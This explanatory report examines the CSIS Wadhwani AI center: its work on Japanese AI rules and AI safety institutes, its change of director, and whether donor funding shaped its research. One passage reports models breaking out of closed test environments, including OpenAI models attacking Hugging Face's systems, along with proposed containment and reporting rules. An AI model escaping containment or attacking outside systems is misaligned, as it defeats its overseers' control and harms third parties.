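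The EU can punish the developer of a high-risk system for skipping a required step, such as keeping technical documentation, even if no one gets hurt, while Japan mostly waits for a harmful result. By May 2025 the Japanese government had also revised 7,983 of 8,162 rules that required people to do tasks such as inspecting equipment by eye, so that companies could use AI and other digital tools instead. Habuka warned that the revisions did not specify which AI systems were good enough to replace a human inspector, or who would be liable when one failed. Companies might therefore hesitate to use AI for these tasks.

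### The network of AI safety institutes

In 2023 governments began setting up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Nine countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in a network, which was to meet for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's founding statement, from a summit in Seoul that May, set no specific goals and left open how the members would work together.

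Allen and Adamson tried to fill that gap with CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), which Microsoft funded. They used public documents and conversations with officials, and found that most of the institutes planned similar work but were very small. Annual budgets were typically around $10 million, though Britain's was about $65 million, and the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. Some members had not yet said whether they would create an institute.

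Allen and Adamson therefore advised the network to do a few projects well. Its members should first publish a research agenda, then agree on a common approach to testing, starting with the definitions of terms such as "red teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). They suggested meeting about every six months, admitting new countries only if they had enough expertise to contribute, and giving more say to members that contributed more. They expected this to put the US and Britain in charge, and they urged the US to earn the lead by committing money and people, partly because the EU might draw on the network's work when it wrote its code for advanced models, almost all of which came from US companies.

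The U.S. Department of Commerce announced at the San Francisco meeting that the United States would be the network's first chair. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

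The recommendation on testing fared better. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members finished their first joint guidance for outside evaluators in 2026. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The guidance is close to what Allen and Adamson asked for, but the Seoul statement had already mentioned shared evaluations and best practices, so the members might well have written it without the paper.

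### From Allen to Mehta

Allen stepped down as director between March and July 2025. He introduced himself as director at CSIS's March 21 event, *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025). By July 30, when he interviewed the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, he was a senior adviser to the center, according to Aldeota Global's *Unpacking the US AI Action Plan* (2025). He kept hosting the center's podcast in that role.

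On November 4, 2025, CSIS (2025) named Aalok Mehta the new director. Mehta came from Google, where he led responsible AI policy, and had earlier run domestic policy at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2. Between those jobs he advised SeedAI, an AI policy nonprofit. He had also worked on technology policy at the White House and the Federal Communications Commission, and on spending bills in the House of Representatives. His doctoral work was on AI competition between the United States and China.

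In April 2026 Allen announced that he was leaving CSIS. He introduced Mehta in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast* as the podcast's new host. Allen now runs Decision Tree Research, which SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen* page describes as an independent firm studying the geopolitics of strategic technologies. He also has a new podcast and a newsletter, which cover much the same subjects as his work at the center.

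### A broader agenda

Mehta's agenda is broader than the national security mission that CSIS gave the center in 2023. It covers competition across the "full AI stack", from data centers and models to applications. It also covers responsible governance and AI's effects on the economy, including retraining and AI literacy. The original mission did not include jobs and training. The agenda doesn't mention military AI, or biotechnology, which CSIS had included in 2023.

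The center's output did not change as quickly. In mid-April 2026, seven of the ten newest items on its CSIS page were about war or weapons, counting a podcast and a transcript that accompanied other items. Kateryna Bondar had written a report on Russia's effort to build its own industry for AI-guided drones and a commentary on Iran's drone attacks in the Gulf. Allen had hosted two of the seven, podcasts on the Pentagon's Project Maven and on the military's use of Anthropic's Claude. Judging by their titles, none of the ten was mainly about jobs or training.

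Mehta's own writing fits the new agenda better. On December 12, 2025, as Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, CSIS published his commentary *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. It was about who should regulate AI inside the United States, whereas the center's best-known governance papers under Allen had been about agreements between countries. Mehta still argued in terms of American leadership.

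By the summer of 2026, several AI developers and Britain's AI institute had reported that models had broken out of closed test environments. In one case, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) blamed both the leading labs' cybersecurity and the government's structures for overseeing AI, and he included his former employer in the criticism.

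UDLAP's *Out of Bounds* (2026), a Mexican university's digest of the commentary, lists enforceable containment standards, mandatory reports when a model escapes during testing, and stronger evaluation requirements. The digest does not clearly separate Mehta's proposals from its own conclusions. If these measures are his, they go well beyond the voluntary code the center had tried to improve in 2024.

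The commentary came out on August 24, the same day Mehta moderated a discussion of the escapes. According to CSIS's *AI Agent Containment Failures* (2026), CSIS and the center held the event with the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, and paid for it from their general funding. Panelists discussed who should be liable for crimes that AI agents commit and whether companies that take precautions should get legal protection. According to the program in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, they also discussed how the government could hire more technical experts and what the executive branch could do without a new law.

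Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports from companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold wanted the government to require reports of incidents, investigate the serious ones and learn more about how companies use their models internally.

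## Whether the donor influenced the work

CSIS disclosed who had paid for that August discussion. Twelve years earlier, in May 2014, it would not release a list of its donors. Andrew Schwartz, the senior vice president for external relations, told a writer who asked for one that "as a matter of policy we don't provide such information". Transparify, which rated think tanks on funding transparency, had recently given CSIS one star out of five. The next day, according to *Heavy Hitters, Deep Pockets*, Schwartz added that the policy was "under review". That September, The New York Times reported in *Foreign Powers Buy Influence at Think Tanks* (2014) that the United Arab Emirates had quietly given more than $1 million toward CSIS's new headquarters.

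CSIS now publishes a yearly list of donors who gave $5,000 or more, grouped into four bands by amount. It says it also names the sponsors of particular projects on its publication and event pages. In *Big Ideas and Big Money*, Freeman and Cleveland-Stout (2025) gave CSIS four out of five stars on their own transparency scale. By their criteria, a think tank with a full yearly list gets the fifth star only if it publishes exact amounts.

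The top donor band starts at $250,000 and has no upper limit, so a gift of that size is listed the same way as one of $5 million. CSIS labels the lists fiscal 2025, but they may be older, since the individual list still includes Henry Kissinger, who died in 2023. Wadhwani is not on the individual list, which fits with the money coming from the foundation.

### Who paid for the reports

The funding statements on the main papers by Allen and the center's other researchers mostly name other sponsors:

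| Work | Named source of funding |
|---|---|
| Allen's paper on the chip controls, 2022 | Schmidt Futures |
| Launch conference, May 2023 | Wadhwani Foundation |
| Allen's study of chipmaking equipment, 2024 | RAND |
| Allen and Adamson on the G7 code, 2024 | Government of Japan |
| Habuka and Socol de la Osa on the G7 code, 2024 | Microsoft |
| Allen and Adamson on AI safety institutes, 2024 | Microsoft |
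| Discussion of AI escapes, August 2026 | General funding of CSIS and the center |

Wadhwani's money probably pays for salaries, running costs and other expenses that a sponsor of a single paper does not cover. Someone who reads only a paper's funding statement would therefore miss the center's largest known donor, although the center's name is a strong hint.

The statements also show that some sponsors had a stake in the subject. Japan had started the process that the paper it sponsored proposed to extend. Microsoft develops AI and would have to follow whatever rules the G7 countries agreed on.

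### The donor's business and his foundation

Wadhwani opened the launch conference with John Hamre, then the head of CSIS. The program for CSIS's *Launch Conference* (2023) listed him as chairman and founder of SymphonyAI and executive chairman of ConcertAI. SymphonyAI sells AI software to businesses, and ConcertAI sells data and software for cancer research. Laws on how companies may use AI could affect both businesses directly. Chip export controls matter much less to them, since neither company makes chips.

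Wadhwani was also a CSIS trustee, but not all trustees give on the same terms. Cause IQ lists a $2 million grant for general operations to CSIS from the family foundation of Thomas Pritzker, the chairman of the board. CSIS could spend that money on any subject, but it accounted for Wadhwani's gift as restricted to one center.

The Wadhwani Foundation presents the center almost as part of its own work. Its *Wadhwani Government AI* describes a program that helps governments adopt AI, with a jobs platform and training for officials in India. The foundation says it "collaborates" with CSIS through the center and that this complements its own projects. It lists digital public infrastructure and public-sector innovation among the center's areas of focus.

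This description fits the center poorly, since the center's best-known work is about chips, weapons and agreements among rich democracies. The foundation's text may also be careless. The page still has placeholder Latin, and it lists the center as "available" in exactly the same regions as the foundation's government software. The description is better evidence of how the foundation wants to present the center than of what it has asked the center to do.

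### The board and the corporate donors

Two other trustees had a closer interest in AI rules. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Julie Sweet of Accenture co-chair the CSIS AI Council. Both addressed the launch conference on May 9, 2023, where two of the three panelists on AI governance came from Google and Accenture. The next day, CSIS (2023) announced that Smith was joining the board, where Sweet already had a seat. Smith was therefore a trustee when Microsoft paid for two of the center's 2024 papers.

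It is unclear whether Wadhwani, Smith and Sweet are still trustees. CSIS's *Board of Trustees & Counselors* lists none of them, but it is out of date, since it still gives Hamre as chief executive and omits Anne Neuberger, whom CSIS appointed in April 2026, according to its *Press Releases*. LittleSis' *Board Members* includes Wadhwani, but it is undated and also includes people who died years ago.

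Many companies affected by the center's work give money to CSIS. On CSIS's *Corporations* list, Amazon and Qualcomm are in the top band. ASML, Google, Microsoft and Samsung gave between $100,000 and $249,999. Nvidia, Meta and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group for US chip companies, gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Accenture and Apple gave less. The three big US makers of chipmaking equipment, whose sales Allen studied, are not on the list.

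Governments with a stake in the chip controls also give to CSIS. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are in the top band of its *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* list, and the Netherlands is in the lowest. CSIS does not state how much of this corporate and government money, if any, went to the center.

### Research on other donors

The most detailed study of how funding affects think tanks, *No such thing as a free donation?* (Egeland and Pelopidas, 2022), is about nuclear weapons. Egeland and Pelopidas examined the donor lists of 45 leading think tanks, including CSIS, and found that all 45 took money from companies that work on nuclear weapons or from governments that rely on them for defense. They then interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who managed grants for donors.

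Censorship was rare, though one former researcher said a think tank had canceled an entire project under pressure from its main funder. Self-censorship was much more common, and all but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it. A former grant manager for a government said recipients knew they might lose future funding if they were "very disloyal". But Egeland and Pelopidas thought donors had the most influence by choosing which people and subjects to fund. An analyst can therefore be sincere and still owe the job to a donor who shares their views.

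The interviews show how donors can influence research, but not how often they do. Egeland and Pelopidas found some of the 13 interviewees through others in the group, and did not try to make the group representative. They did not test whether think tanks with more of this money reached different conclusions. Donors may have unusually strong influence in nuclear policy, because few will pay for work that questions nuclear deterrence. For its AI work, CSIS can get money from companies, governments and foundations that disagree with one another.

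Freeman and Cleveland-Stout covered more kinds of policy but measured only money and did not compare it with what CSIS published. They work at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes what it considers an overly militarized US foreign policy. They used think tanks' own disclosures to add up gifts from governments and large military contractors to 50 US think tanks from 2019 to 2023. CSIS received at least $4.1 million from the contractors, the third-highest total. They left out most foundations and individuals, so their figures don't cover Wadhwani's gift.

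The closest parallel to the center's work is an older CSIS study of drone exports. Lipton and Williams (2016) used emails they obtained through public records requests to report on it in *How Think Tanks Amplify Corporate America's Influence*, a New York Times investigation that WGBH (2016) also published. In 2013 General Atomics, which makes the Predator drone, wanted to sell more drones abroad. It gave CSIS tens of thousands of dollars, and CSIS invited the company's staff, other drone makers and US officials to private meetings on drone policy. One session was called "Political obstacles to export".

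The lead researcher, Samuel Brannen, published a report in February 2014 that favored easing the export rules, and then pressed officials to adopt its recommendations. A year later, the State Department clarified its rules and moved ahead with a sale of unarmed Predators to the United Arab Emirates.

Hamre denied that CSIS had done anything improper. "We do not lobby," he told The New York Times, adding that CSIS would not represent any donor before the government. CorpWatch's *General Atomics Funded U.S. Think Tank That Promoted Increased Drone Exports* reports that he also called the money a small membership contribution, not payment for the project. But CSIS thanked General Atomics in its report for the company's financial support. The company said CSIS had not shown it the findings before publication.

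The emails are good evidence that General Atomics got access to officials through CSIS. They don't prove that the company dictated the report or that the report changed the policy, which many others also wanted to change. General Atomics is still a CSIS donor and is now in the top band of its corporate list.

Defenders of think tanks usually argue that no single donor is worth the damage to a think tank's reputation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Debate Over Foreign Funding of U.S. Think Tanks* (2014) makes this argument and adds that think tanks have many donors with competing interests and scholars who disagree with each other. This describes CSIS fairly well, since other CSIS researchers published some of the sharpest criticism of the chip controls. It applies less well to the center, where one donor's commitment made up most of the restricted money.

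### Did Wadhwani shape the conclusions?

Donor influence can mean any effect a funder has on what an organization studies, concludes or leaves out. A donor might dictate conclusions, choose which researchers to fund or steer them toward certain topics. Researchers might also censor themselves without the donor asking.

No one appears to have published an allegation that Wadhwani did any of this, but there is also little sign that anyone has investigated. The New York Times published both its investigations years before the center existed, and the Quincy researchers did not count gifts like his.

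The evidence is strongest against the idea that Wadhwani dictated conclusions. Allen argued for the chip controls six months before Wadhwani committed the money and was still defending them in late 2025. The controls barely affect Wadhwani's companies, so he had no obvious business reason to want Allen to support them.

The center has also taken positions that could cost CSIS donors money. On chips, Allen argued for tighter limits on sales by Nvidia and ASML, which both give to CSIS, whereas in the drone case CSIS argued for the looser export rules that its donor wanted. Allen's position is real evidence of independence from the two companies, but CSIS risked little money by it. Even at the top of its band, Nvidia's gift would be less than 0.2% of what CSIS spends in a year.

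The positions on AI regulation only partly match a software company's interests. Habuka supported Japan's light rules, which would suit most companies that sell AI. But Mehta opposed Trump's order against state AI laws, although a company that sells software nationwide would probably find a single set of rules easier to follow. In 2026 Mehta also criticized the security of the leading labs, including OpenAI, in which Microsoft is a major investor.

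The sponsored papers are harder to judge. The Japan-funded paper called the G7 code too vague, but it also recommended a larger role for the Japanese-led process. The Microsoft-funded paper by Habuka and Socol de la Osa proposed a single reporting format that would save large companies work. It also suggested certification and compensation for victims, which could cost those companies money. The authors may simply have recommended what they believed, and a sponsor could have chosen them for those beliefs.

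### Did the money shape who worked on what?

Wadhwani's clearest influence was in deciding what to fund. He made Allen's side of the argument better funded without needing to change anyone's mind. His commitment took Allen's program from one of the smallest at CSIS, measured by restricted funding, to the largest. The CSIS researchers who thought the controls were backfiring could still publish, but none of their programs had as much restricted funding.

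It is unclear whether Wadhwani meant to influence the center's work. Allen was already running CSIS's AI work before the chip controls existed, so he was the obvious person to lead a new AI center, whatever he thought about chips. CSIS has not said whether Wadhwani had any part in choosing him or, later, Mehta.

There is some evidence that the center's topics moved toward the foundation's interests. Mehta's agenda added retraining and AI literacy, and the foundation runs training programs and is developing a jobs platform in India. But AI's effect on jobs had become a major political issue by the time Mehta took over, so a new director could easily have chosen the topic without a donor's encouragement. The center's publications in spring 2026 were still mostly about war.

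Of the fields CSIS announced in 2023, biotechnology is the closest to ConcertAI's work on cancer, but the center's main reports are not about it. This is also evidence that Wadhwani did not steer the center toward his own business.

Self-censorship is much harder to rule out, because there is no record of a paper that nobody proposed. None of the center's best-known reports is about the business software that SymphonyAI sells or the market power of Microsoft and other large technology companies. An innocent explanation is that CSIS set the center up to work on national security, which has little to do with these subjects, so its researchers may never have considered them.

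The pressure could also grow over time. One analyst told Egeland and Pelopidas that it helped to have a funder who could not easily withdraw the money. A commitment of several years gives the center some of that protection, but less as the money runs out, which could happen around the end of 2027. The center's researchers therefore have more reason to avoid offending Wadhwani now than they did in 2023, even if he has never asked them for anything.
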